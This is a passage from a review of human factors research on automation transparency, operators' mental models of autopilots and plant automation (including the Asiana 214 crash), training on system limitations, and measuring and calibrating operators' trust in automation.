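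Situation awareness either improved or stayed the same. It improved, for example, when an uninhabited aircraft displayed its past, present and projected flight path. It stayed the same when a robot that already announced an obstacle and which way it was turning also explained that the turn was to avoid a collision. Most people could have guessed that reason, so we can't infer much from this result about more useful explanations.

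Workload rose in only two of the experiments and stayed the same or fell in the rest. Neither increase looks like overload. In one experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked at the fuller display for longer at a time. In the other, the main difference was in ratings of physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

The results for performance were more mixed. In one experiment, people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones. In others, people began evasive manoeuvres sooner or evaluated plans faster. But in another, people responded more slowly to proposed plans, and yet another found little evidence that people who monitored a robotic squad member got better at spotting targets around it.

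Van de Merwe and colleagues think transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance without adding workload, at least when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it. But their account of the 17 experiments gives several reasons for caution. Twelve used people without expertise in the work, typically students or local residents. Four used experts, but in two of these the experts were ordinary drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Experimenters also measured the same thing in different ways. One experiment found better situation awareness when it tested what people knew about the situation, but not when it used a questionnaire asking them to rate their own awareness. The questionnaire may mostly measure confidence.

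Every experiment also compared displays that added information in steps, so a benefit could come from a single useful item and the rest could be clutter.

Skraaning and colleagues were more sceptical when they examined the trials based on the SAT model. Task performance sometimes improved as predicted, but did not reliably rise from one level of the model to the next. One experiment reported only small gains in situation awareness. They judged it too early to consider the model validated.

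More recent studies have included at least some professionals. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the display when it included the system's reasoning. That delay is acceptable for a navigator with several minutes before a possible collision, but the same design could be a poor choice for a pilot with less time.

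### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The most realistic evidence in the review comes from Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. They ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in simulators of a whole nuclear power plant. The first two concerned controllers, protection systems, interlocks (which block an action under unsafe conditions) and other automation that acts on individual components. Operators can easily overlook this kind of automation, because a valve that closes automatically looks the same as one closed by a colleague.

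The more transparent control room showed automatic activity next to the affected components and had dedicated displays for following controllers and automatic programs in detail. It also gave spoken messages about some of the automation's activities. With these additions, crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more process deviations, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex. Their rated situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

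In the third experiment, automation carried out the procedures for a cold start-up of the plant, while the crew watched and intervened if something interrupted it. Two extra displays showed the automation's current step, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Crews with these displays did no better at achieving their goals, and their workload and situation awareness did not change. They detected fewer deviations in the process and checked the plant's information less often.

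Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency may be a powerful remedy for the hidden effects of component-level automation, but they warn designers not to assume that it works for automation that acts as an agent. A plausible reason is that the two kinds of display direct attention to different places. Operators can learn about the automation from a symbol beside a valve while they are looking at the plant. To read a separate page about the agent, they have to look away from the plant, and after seeing a list of completed steps they may assume that they need not check the plant itself. Crews without the extra displays had to work out what was happening from temperatures, pressures and other process data, the same data they would use to notice a deviation.

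The experiments cannot confirm this explanation, because the first two also used some dedicated displays, and the crew's role changed in the third along with the type of automation. An experimenter could test it by keeping the start-up automation but showing its activity on the ordinary plant displays instead of separate ones. Even without that test, the result is a good reason to measure how well operators watch the process as well as how well they understand the agent, since a trial that measured only understanding would have missed the harm.

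### Choosing vehicles with an imperfect aid

The vehicle-selection experiments use students and a much simpler task, but they measure acceptance of correct advice separately from rejection of wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students completed 200 missions each with an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. Among those who received no information about the aid's confidence, the fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 85 to 91 percent, but rejection of wrong advice barely changed, from 72 to 73 percent. With the fuller display, these students also made correct decisions about a second faster, found the work slightly easier and trusted the aid more.

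The design of the display may partly explain this. When the aid is right, participants can confirm its advice by glancing at the bars. But the bars and outlines show the result of the aid's own calculation, so when that calculation is faulty, they may support the wrong vehicle just as clearly. To find the error, participants have to compare the symbols and numbers on the chart with those on the map, which takes more work than agreeing with the aid.

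#### When the aid is more or less reliable

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an aid that was either 65 or 90 percent reliable. The medium-transparency display showed the aid's final score for each capability, and the high-transparency display also showed how the aid had calculated each score. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate, so accepting correct advice counted as a success only if both answers were right.

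With the medium display, people scored lower on this measure when the aid was less reliable, but with the high display, reliability made no significant difference. Seeing the calculation apparently prevented disuse by letting people recognise good advice from an aid they had often seen fail.

Added transparency did not prevent misuse. Participants using the 90 percent reliable aid rejected 67 percent of its wrong advice with the medium-transparency display and 65 percent with the high-transparency one. Those using the 65 percent reliable aid with the high-transparency display rejected 76 percent. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examine the display less closely when the aid has a good record. This is consistent with the automation conundrum, but the evidence here is weak. The overall test for a combined effect of reliability and transparency on rejection was not significant, and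 participants with the 90 percent aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions, so a single decision could change one person's rejection rate by eight percentage points or more.

#### When the display gives no advice

If recommendations discourage people from thinking, a designer could show the aid's analysis and let the operator draw the conclusion. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Different groups saw no analysis, a medium amount or a large amount, and each student completed half the missions with recommendations and half without.

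Students judged the accuracy of the analysis slightly better when it came without a recommendation, at 94 percent against 93. But without a recommendation they chose the right vehicle less often, on 85 percent of missions instead of 89. The analysis significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation accompanied it. Students who had both were right on 91 percent of missions, more often than either students who had only the analysis (86 percent) or the aid alone (82.5 percent).

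This is fairly good evidence against simply removing the advice, at least for an aid of this quality. It is weaker evidence that analysis needs a recommendation to be useful. The analysis had a significant effect in only one condition, but a direct test showed no difference between the two effects.

#### When people can ask for more

Interfaces could also show the details only on request, since someone who asks for information may be more likely to read it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which reports two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The students asked for the high-transparency display on 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, even though it appeared at once and caused little clutter. Of the 161 students, 33 never asked for it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, students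 asked for it mostly on missions they had rated as harder. Telling them that a mistake on a particular mission would cost them more of their bonus made no significant difference.

Having the choice did not improve accuracy compared with either fixed display, and in the first experiment it made the work feel harder. However, the experiments were a poor test of the idea because the fixed high-transparency display did not significantly improve sensitivity over the low one in either experiment, which left little benefit for the choice to add to. The first experiment also mixed the two fixed displays from one mission to the next, which may have kept participants from developing a routine for reading the high-transparency display. In the second, where each display had its own block of missions, the high-transparency display helped students who used it in the last block but not those who used it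 in the first. People may need practice before extra information helps them, so a short trial with novices could easily miss the benefit.

#### The pooled result

Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these two experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. Across all six, participants with the fuller display accepted correct advice more often, had better overall sensitivity and made correct decisions faster. Their workload fell and their trust rose. They did not get better at rejecting wrong advice, and they leaned more towards agreeing, as in the invented example.

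Pooling reduces the influence of chance in any one experiment, and the group deserves credit for including its own disappointing results. But all six experiments used the same task and style of display. If the bar chart makes errors hard to find, that flaw affects the whole analysis, and a display that highlighted discrepancies might do better. The experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review that found better rejection suggests that the pattern is not inevitable.

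Added transparency may also make decisions worse. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency lowered both participants' sensitivity and their rejection of wrong advice. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, earlier experiments found that transparency did not offset the loss of accuracy caused by high time pressure or a second task.

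### Explanations in advance and estimates of confidence

An interface does not have to explain each recommendation as it makes it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied an aid that advises a ship's navigator which way to turn to avoid a collision. Participants learned collision rules that favour turning right and passing behind the other ship. In an earlier study, the aid considered only safety and efficiency, and participants often rejected its advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues added the collision rules to the aid's calculation and told 72 students in advance that the aid considered these rules.

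Students followed correct advice to turn left 61 percent of the time, up from 48 percent in the earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. If both changes are real, this explanation increased acceptance of good advice and reduced acceptance of bad advice, which the vehicle displays failed to do. A student who knows that the aid accounts for the rule can interpret advice to turn left as a deliberate exception instead of an oversight.

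The comparison is weak, however, because it is between two separate studies and the aid's algorithm changed along with the instructions. The explanation may therefore not have caused the improvement. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations. Pharmer and colleagues elsewhere give the earlier rate for left turns as 63 percent, perhaps counting different trials, and 61 percent would be no improvement on that. They also report in one place that the ships passed each other at safer distances than before and in another that they did not. A proper test would give the same aid to two groups and explain it to only one.

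Their second experiment did randomly assign who saw the explanation, and it found no benefit. Half of the 56 students saw the aid's confidence as a percentage beside each recommendation. They followed the aid's turning advice about as often as the other students. They followed 61 percent of its wrong advice, compared with 51 percent in the other group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

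The confidence percentages the aid displayed may have been too similar to be useful. They ranged only from 65 to 80 percent, although the aid was right on every easy problem and on about 59 percent of the hard ones. A student could reasonably have read every confidence percentage as "fairly sure".

The vehicle experiments suggest that a clearer signal does not solve the problem either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, some students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned in training that these meant 90 and 60 percent. The labels were accurate, and students accepted more of the advice when the aid was highly confident. But they then rejected only 64 percent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 74 percent when it was somewhat confident. Overall, students who saw the labels were no more accurate than those who didn't. Operators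 can use a confidence estimate to decide when to look harder, but it doesn't help them find the error.

### A cheap gain or unearned agreement?

If all decisions count equally, added transparency appears to have large benefits and few drawbacks. In the pooled vehicle experiments, operators made better decisions in less time and with less effort, and few trials of any kind found a serious drawback. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Disuse of reliable automation also does harm. If operators ignore a reliable warning system after a few false alarms, a display that helps them recognise its correct warnings could save lives, even if they become no better at detecting false ones.

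The sceptical interpretation is that transparency mostly makes automation more persuasive. People trust it and agree with it more, but they catch no more of its mistakes. The nuclear crews who could follow the agent's activities in detail checked the plant less. This matters most where the automation is usually right and the operator is there to catch the exceptions, because the average result then comes almost entirely from cases where agreeing was correct.

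Sensitivity improved in the pooled result, so "unearned" is too harsh a word for it. If people had simply agreed more with everything, they would have rejected less of the wrong advice, and on average they did not. But the improvement does not justify treating a more transparent display as a safeguard against wrong advice. The evidence favours adding the information to a planning tool whose errors are easy to correct. If a system's rare errors could kill someone, the designer should assume that operators will reject wrong advice only as often as before, until a trial with that display and trained operators shows otherwise.

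When added transparency doesn't help participants reject wrong advice, they may not be looking at the part of the display that reveals the error, or they may look and not understand it. Accuracy scores cannot distinguish these, so Gegoff and colleagues recommend in both of their papers tracking people's eyes or covering the information until they choose to uncover it. If people don't look, giving them a reason to may help. Loft and colleagues reported in 2023 that higher stakes led people to check advice more and reject more of the wrong advice in a similar task, although Tatasciore and colleagues used the same method and found no such effect. If people look and still miss the error, the display needs to change, for instance by marking every condition on the route that the aid left out of its calculation.

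A trial that measures how often operators reject wrong advice also needs to include enough of it. With an aid that is right 99 percent of the time, an operator would have to make 2,000 decisions to encounter 20 errors. Experimenters can make the aid fail more often, but participants will then watch it more closely than they would at work, and the trial will probably overestimate how many errors they would catch there. It is better to keep failures rare for each person and test many more people, although this is expensive when the participants are licensed operators.

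## Building and checking the operator's mental model

A display helps only operators who know what it implies, and they learn much of that from other sources. They build their mental models from manuals, courses, experience and the displays themselves.

Manuals are often a poor guide to the exceptions. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to list the rules by which the autopilot of one version of the Boeing 737 changes mode. He began with the operations manual, but found it incomplete, incoherent and wrong in places. It described the conditions in which the autopilot leaves vertical speed mode by itself, but not in the sections about that mode. To complete the list, he needed a maintenance training manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and several simulator sessions, research that few pilots could do for themselves. The list contained 44 rules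 for just four modes, and he estimated that the whole autopilot had more than one or two hundred.

Displays can also give operators the wrong mental model. Pilots of this 737 can select VNAV, a mode in which the autopilot follows a vertical path calculated by the flight computer. If the aircraft levels off at an intermediate altitude, the mode display changes to "ALT HOLD", although VNAV is still active. The only clue is a label in another part of the display. A pilot who learned the modes by watching the display would reasonably conclude that the autopilot had left VNAV.

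Experience corrects many of these mistakes, but it mostly teaches operators about the conditions they meet often.

### How operators lose the exceptions to a rule

Javaux proposed two processes that simplify a pilot's mental model. In one of them, frequential simplification, people drop a condition from a rule because it is almost always true when they use the rule. For example, pressing the altitude hold switch on the 737 normally makes the aircraft level off, but it does nothing once the autopilot is following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Pilots use the switch on most flights but seldom need to level off on the glideslope, so they remember only that the switch works. When air traffic control asks for a late level-off, they press the switch repeatedly without success. They should first disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors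 and re-engage the autopilot.

In inferential simplification, people learn one general rule in place of several similar ones and extend it to a case that it doesn't fit. In several of the 737's climb modes, the autopilot automatically levels off at the selected altitude. Pilots tend to assume the same of go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing. With both autopilots engaged, however, the aircraft keeps climbing past the selected altitude unless two further conditions hold. The selected altitude must have been more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began, and the stabiliser must be in a position that a single autopilot can handle.

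Frequential simplification leads to the same mistake, because both conditions are nearly always true. Pilots also perform few go-arounds, so they have little experience to counter the general rule. The cockpit has a warning light for the stabiliser, but it is steady red and at the edge of the pilot's vision while the pilot is concentrating on another display.

Javaux called his results preliminary. He relied on instructors' estimates of how often each condition occurs, and mostly explained errors people already knew about. His better evidence is that he also predicted some difficulties nobody had reported to him, which instructors then confirmed.

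Frequential simplification makes a nearly universal rule hazardous. Suppose that an exception occurs independently in a share q of uses, and that meeting it once is enough to learn it for good. The chance that an operator has not met it after n uses is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the chance of meeting it for the first time on the next use is q × (1 − q)ⁿ. For an operator who has completed 100 uses in training:

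| How often the exception occurs | Chance of not having met it in training | Chance of a first encounter on the next use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 use in 2 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 use in 20 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 1 use in 1,000 | 90% | 0.09% |

The rarest exception is about three times as likely as the 1-in-20 exception to surprise this operator on the next use, even though it occurs one-fiftieth as often. Operators encounter the common exceptions in training, with an instructor beside them, and the rare ones in service. The near-subset test looks for rules of this kind. The problem is probably worse in practice than the table suggests, because people also forget exceptions they have seen.

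### Twenty pilots and a flight management system

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well airline pilots understood the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route. Fourteen of the 20 volunteers had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco that included both routine and unusual tasks. The experimenters asked questions in quiet moments without stopping the simulation.

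| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up an approach | Fewer than 6 of 20 had any difficulty |
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out a necessary step |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 15 of 20 could not name both |
| Say at what altitude go-around mode becomes available | 15 of 20 did not know |
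| Say how to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the radio beams | 7 of 20 knew no method, and only 3 knew all three |
| Predict the effect of losing the glideslope signal below 1,500 feet | 85% did not know |

The aborted take-off fits Javaux's account closely. Above 64 knots, a pilot can abort by pulling the thrust levers back. Below that speed, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, is still moving the levers towards take-off power and will push them forward again if the pilot lets go, so the pilot has to disconnect it first. Pilots usually practise the more dangerous high-speed case, and 16 of the 20 described the high-speed procedure. When the experimenters asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised their mistake. One of the four who had answered correctly at once did not know why the autothrottle had to be disconnected.

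Experience helped less than one might expect, as the trainees and experienced pilots differed greatly on only three tasks. One was to predict what happens if the pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode. All six trainees got this wrong, but only five of the 14 experienced pilots did. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can work around gaps in their knowledge by keeping to a few familiar methods. The system's poor feedback also gives them little chance to discover a mistake.

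Some pilots could recite a fact but did not use it when needed, a problem Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. Pilots also seemed overconfident, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Asking operators whether they understand a system is therefore a poor test of their understanding.

The experimenters chose situations likely to expose gaps, so these shares do not show how often pilots make such errors in service. The pilots also only described what they would do in the aborted take-off, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked. But the difference between routine and unusual tasks is too large to dismiss, and a test of routine tasks alone would have missed most of these gaps.

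### Asiana 214: an exception the pilot had probably been taught

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change mode. But he had already set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing. This was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. The autothrottle does not control airspeed in that mode (NTSB, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*). None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change.

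The selected approach speed was 137 knots. The airspeed fell to 109 knots before one of the pilots pushed the thrust levers forward, too late to climb away. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

The pilot flying Asiana Airlines Flight 214 believed that the autothrottle was "always working" (Lacagnina, *Mismanaged Descent*, 2014). This was nearly true, because the 777's autothrottle has a "wake-up" function that normally engages it if the aircraft gets too slow, but the function does not work in HOLD. The NTSB concluded in its report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), that the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation led him to deactivate speed control by accident.

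Roger Cox investigated the crew's operations for the NTSB and traced this gap to their training. He writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception and the airline's training slides did not mention it. The simulator session demonstrated the wake-up function but not the case where it fails. Many of the other Boeing 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know about the exception either.

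One instructor knew about the exception because he had encountered it several times on approaches. He taught it to his students, including the pilot of flight 214. Telling the pilot once was not enough, since he may have forgotten the exception, as frequential simplification would predict, or never properly understood it.

The autothrottle's behaviour also depended on the flight directors. If both their switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held 137 knots. The crew meant to turn both off and then one back on, but the switches were never off together. Few pilots could be expected to work out the effect on airspeed while correcting a bad approach.

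A wrong mental model was only one cause. The NTSB also blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing, and it listed fatigue as a contributing factor. Cox points out that the weather was clear and 28 seconds passed between the speed dropping below 137 knots and the attempt to add power. A crew that watched the airspeed could have landed safely without understanding HOLD. The NTSB recommended better training and documentation on the autothrottle's modes and automatic activation. It also called for a simpler design and more practice in manual flying, which would help even when a pilot's model is wrong.

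### Describing limitations and demonstrating failures

Trainers can describe a system's limitations in advance, let trainees experience them, or do both. In 2013 Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested the effect of descriptions on 51 people who used adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator. One group read a realistic account of everything that could go wrong, another read an idealised account that left out the problems, and a third read an incorrect one. All three groups then drove with the same system three times over six weeks.

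Experience brought the mental models of the misinformed groups closer to reality. But the initial description still mattered, according to Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. The more drivers had to revise their model, the less they trusted and accepted the system. The idealised description raised trust at first, but trust then fell steadily as drivers met unexpected limitations. Beggiato concludes that trial and error without accompanying information is not enough to produce stable trust.

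This is a good reason to describe limitations honestly from the start, but operators forget some of what they are told. In the on-road study *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 drivers read the manual for an adaptive cruise control and then drive the same route ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget the limitations they did not meet on the road. Frequential simplification predicts this forgetting, so a test taken just after training will overestimate what drivers know two months later.

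Knowledge of a system's limitations matters when the system fails. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' mental models of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. Training that teaches drivers when the system will fail may therefore achieve more than training that only makes them more wary.

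Demonstrating failures also makes people check the automation more. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. They told some participants that the aid could be wrong, and let others also see it make mistakes during training. Participants who had seen the mistakes later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not all of it. The researchers concluded that such training might not completely prevent this kind of complacency.

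The experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. Its test also used wrong diagnoses, the kind of failure demonstrated in the training, so it does not show that people would become more alert to other failures, such as a missing alarm.

In 2013 Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams reported that 18 airline pilots handled abnormal events well in a simulator when the events were presented as they had been in training. When the same kinds of events came unexpectedly, the pilots responded more slowly and less consistently. If training transfers imperfectly even to another version of the same event, trainers should not count on it to prepare operators for failures they have never been shown.

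A sensible training programme would describe all the important limitations at the start, then demonstrate the dangerous ones without warning and in varied circumstances. It would repeat the rare ones, because operators seldom encounter them in ordinary work. Nobody has established the best interval between repetitions, so trainers have to find it by retesting people. Explaining the reason for a limitation may also help. Navigators, for example, may have found an aid's advice easier to interpret when they were told that it took account of the collision rules.

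### A procedure for checking a mental model

An audit of the automation lists its rules and their exceptions, which can be used to write a test of the operator's mental model. Rushby suggests a way to choose the most important questions before any operator takes part. The analyst simplifies the model taught in the training material in the ways Javaux describes, then uses model checking to compare the result with the real system. Any disagreement points to a mistake that operators are likely to make even if the manual is correct.

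The trainer can then test each operator as follows.

1. **Ask for the next state.** Describe the current mode, the conditions and an action, and ask what the automation will do. For the 777, a question could be: "You are descending in flight level change and have pulled the thrust levers to idle by hand. The speed falls below the selected value. What does the autothrottle do?" Do not offer a list of answers, since this can remind operators of a condition they had forgotten.
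2. **Pause a simulation.** Stop it at an unannounced moment, hide the displays, and ask which mode is active, what the automation is trying to achieve and what it will do next. This reveals inert knowledge, because operators have to apply what they know while they are busy. Pausing does interrupt the work, so also ask some questions in quiet moments while the simulation continues, as Sarter and Woods did.
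3. **Ask for an explanation.** Have the operator say why the automation will behave that way and what would change the answer. This separates understanding from a memorised response, such as that of the pilot who knew to disconnect the autothrottle but not why.
4. **Ask how sure the operator is.** A confident wrong answer is more dangerous than an admitted gap, because the operator has no reason to look anything up.
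5. **Repeat the test weeks or months later with new examples.** Otherwise it may only measure what the operator remembers from the last lesson.

The trainer should score answers about common conditions separately from answers about exceptions. A hypothetical ten-question test might have nine questions about common conditions and one about an exception.

| | Common conditions | Exceptional condition | Total |
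|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 9 of 9 (100%) | 0 of 1 (0%) | 90% |
| Operator B | 8 of 9 (89%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 90% |

Both operators would pass if the required total were 80 percent, but the exception would surprise operator A. The total also depends on the mix of questions. If the test had five questions of each kind and operator A again got every exception question wrong, A's total would fall to 50 percent with no change in A's knowledge.

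One question is too little evidence that an operator understands an exception. Operator B might have guessed, and a guess between two answers is right half the time. Someone guessing on four such questions would get them all right only once in 16 attempts. The trainer still needs to test the common conditions, because an operator who expected the automation to fail everywhere would do well on the exceptions and then reject good help. For exceptions that could kill someone, the trainer should require a correct answer to each one, rather than let a good average make up for a miss.

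### When an update changes the behaviour

A correct mental model can become wrong if the manufacturer changes the software. On the 737 that Javaux studied, the autopilot leaves vertical speed mode if the airspeed falls too far below the selected value. The threshold was 5 knots, but it depended on the version of the flight computer's software. A pilot could therefore learn the threshold on one aircraft and be wrong about another of the same type.

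Cars now receive such changes over the internet, usually with no training for the driver. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change how its Autopilot driver-assistance system monitored drivers, and made the change through a software update. The update added warnings and checks on the driver's attention. It also offered a setting in which one pull of a stalk switched on both automatic steering and cruise control. Without that setting, the first pull switched on only cruise control, and a second pull added automatic steering.

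The setting simplified the controls for drivers who chose it, but the same action could then have different results in two otherwise identical cars. A driver who borrowed a car could pull the stalk once and wrongly believe that the car was steering itself. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

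Release notes are a weak remedy because they are another description, and experienced operators have the strongest habits to overcome. It is better to treat the old version of the system as the operator's mental model. Rushby proposes comparing a model of one aircraft with the behaviour of another to find what pilots need to learn when they move between them. Comparing two versions of the software in the same way would list every situation in which an experienced operator's expectations will now be wrong.

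The manufacturer can then decide whether each difference is worth the confusion it will cause. For those it keeps, it should tell operators which familiar action will now have a different result and what that result will be, and show this the first time the situation arises. Where a mistake could be dangerous, operators should practise the new behaviour and pass the relevant test questions before using the update. They should also answer questions about similar functions that have not changed, since they may wrongly apply the new rule to those.

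## Measuring trust and matching it to what the system can do

An operator can answer every question about a system's exceptions correctly and still rely on it at the wrong times. To detect this, a researcher has to measure how much the operator trusts the system, how the operator uses it, and how well it performs in each condition. Calibration compares trust with capability, so without measuring capability, a researcher can't tell whether a high trust rating is overtrust or a fair judgement of a good system.

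### Stated trust, reliance and capability

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Some use questionnaires with many statements to agree or disagree with. Others repeat a single question. In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek asked drivers in a simulator, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?", and the drivers answered aloud on a scale from 1 to 7. A single question takes a few seconds and can track trust through a drive, but the answer is imprecise and doesn't show why a score is low. A questionnaire covers more, but participants often fill it in at the end, when they remember some moments better than others.

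A study's conclusion can depend on when researchers measure trust. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more. One used a questionnaire after the session and found late failures worse, possibly because they were fresher in people's minds. The other added up ratings from the whole session and found early failures worse. Ebinger and colleagues suspect that this was also an artefact, because sessions with a late failure ended before researchers could collect many of the low ratings that followed. They instead compared each driver's ratings just before and just after a failure. Trust fell by an average of 31 percent after early failures and 35 percent after late ones, but the difference was not significant.

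Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that many trust measures lack objectivity, reliability or validity. For example, people tend to respond differently to negatively worded statements, which can make distrust look like a separate attitude when it may just be low trust. Researchers also reword validated questionnaires, and the new version may not measure the same thing. A driver may trust a car in general but not in a particular critical situation, so it is better to ask about each condition separately than to ask about "the system".

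Reliance is easier to observe than trust because researchers can count how often operators accept advice, switch to manual control or look away from the task. But behaviour can be ambiguous too. A driver who watches the road instead of a video may distrust the car, or may just find the road more interesting.

Capability figures have to come from tests or service records, separately for each condition the audit identified. Rare conditions provide little data. If a system is right 70 percent of the time in rain and engineers test it there 20 times, their estimate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so they couldn't tell whether an operator who expected 80 percent was trusting it too much.

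### An operator who is right on average

Suppose that a system is 99 percent reliable in clear weather, which accounts for 70 percent of its use, and 70 percent reliable in rain. Its average reliability is

0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 70% = 90.3%

In 1,000 uses, the system fails 7 times in clear weather and 90 times in rain, so about 93 percent of its failures happen in rain.

Three operators estimate how often the system will be right in clear weather and in rain. The calibration error in each condition is the operator's estimate minus the system's reliability. One measure of resolution is the change in the estimate between clear weather and rain, divided by the change in reliability. A value of 0 means the operator does not distinguish the conditions, and 1 means that trust changes exactly as much as reliability.

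To see how trust affects results, suppose also that all three operators succeed 85 percent of the time when they do the task by hand, in any weather. They know this and use the automation only when they trust it more than themselves.

| | Clear weather | Rain | Average error | Resolution | Failures in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System's reliability** | 99% | 70% | | | |
| **Operator A expects** | 90% | 90% | −0.3 points | 0 | 97 |
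| **Operator B expects** | 95% | 75% | −1.3 points | 0.69 | 52 |
| **Operator C expects** | 80% | 51% | −19 points | 1 | 150 |

Operator A's average trust matches the automation's average reliability almost exactly, but A leaves the automation on in the rain. Operator B's average trust is slightly further off, but B takes over when it rains and has just over half as many failures as A. A study that compared only these averages would rank A first.

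Good resolution isn't enough either. Operator C has perfect resolution but the worst result, because C distrusts the system too much to ever use it. A study should report the error in each condition, how often the condition occurs, and how much harm a failure there would do.

Trust ratings from real studies usually can't be subtracted from a system's reliability, or the reverse. A rating of 5 out of 7 is not a probability, so it can't be directly compared with a reliability of 70 percent. Researchers can instead check whether ratings rise and fall with the system's capability, or ask operators to estimate its reliability as a percentage. Such an estimate captures only what operators believe about reliability, which is one part of trust, but researchers can check it against the system's record.

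### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated milk plant

The rule that these three operators follow comes from experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant, two of which Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Participants could leave the controllers on automatic or run the process by hand. They used the automation when they trusted it and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

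Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. This spread makes sense if a single defect could affect both functions, but if they fail for unrelated reasons, it keeps the operator from using a function that works well.

Losing trust in a machine over harmless faults is also more reasonable than it seems. A pump that sometimes deviates from its setting may do no damage today, but the operator has learned that it behaves irregularly and can't be sure the next deviation will be harmless.

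Muir and Moray also concluded that trust rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. But Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, report that they had earlier tried and failed to replicate this sequence. In that earlier study, which used undergraduates and a simulated plant, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout.

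John Lee and Moray used the plant to study how trust changes over time. They fitted a time-series model in which trust depends on earlier trust as well as on recent performance and faults, so a fault can still affect trust after the plant is working again. They also explained why trust alone is a poor guide to what operators do. In four experiments in Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), participants rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. They generally used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and took manual control when it did not.

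Two operators with the same trust may therefore behave differently, and either may misjudge their own ability. This makes Bainbridge's worry about lost practice more serious, because an operator whose skill has faded but whose confidence has not will take over from automation that would have done better. Researchers also need to measure manual performance in each condition, because operators can estimate the system's reliability correctly and still not know whether they could do better themselves.

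### Signallers who understood the system intervened less

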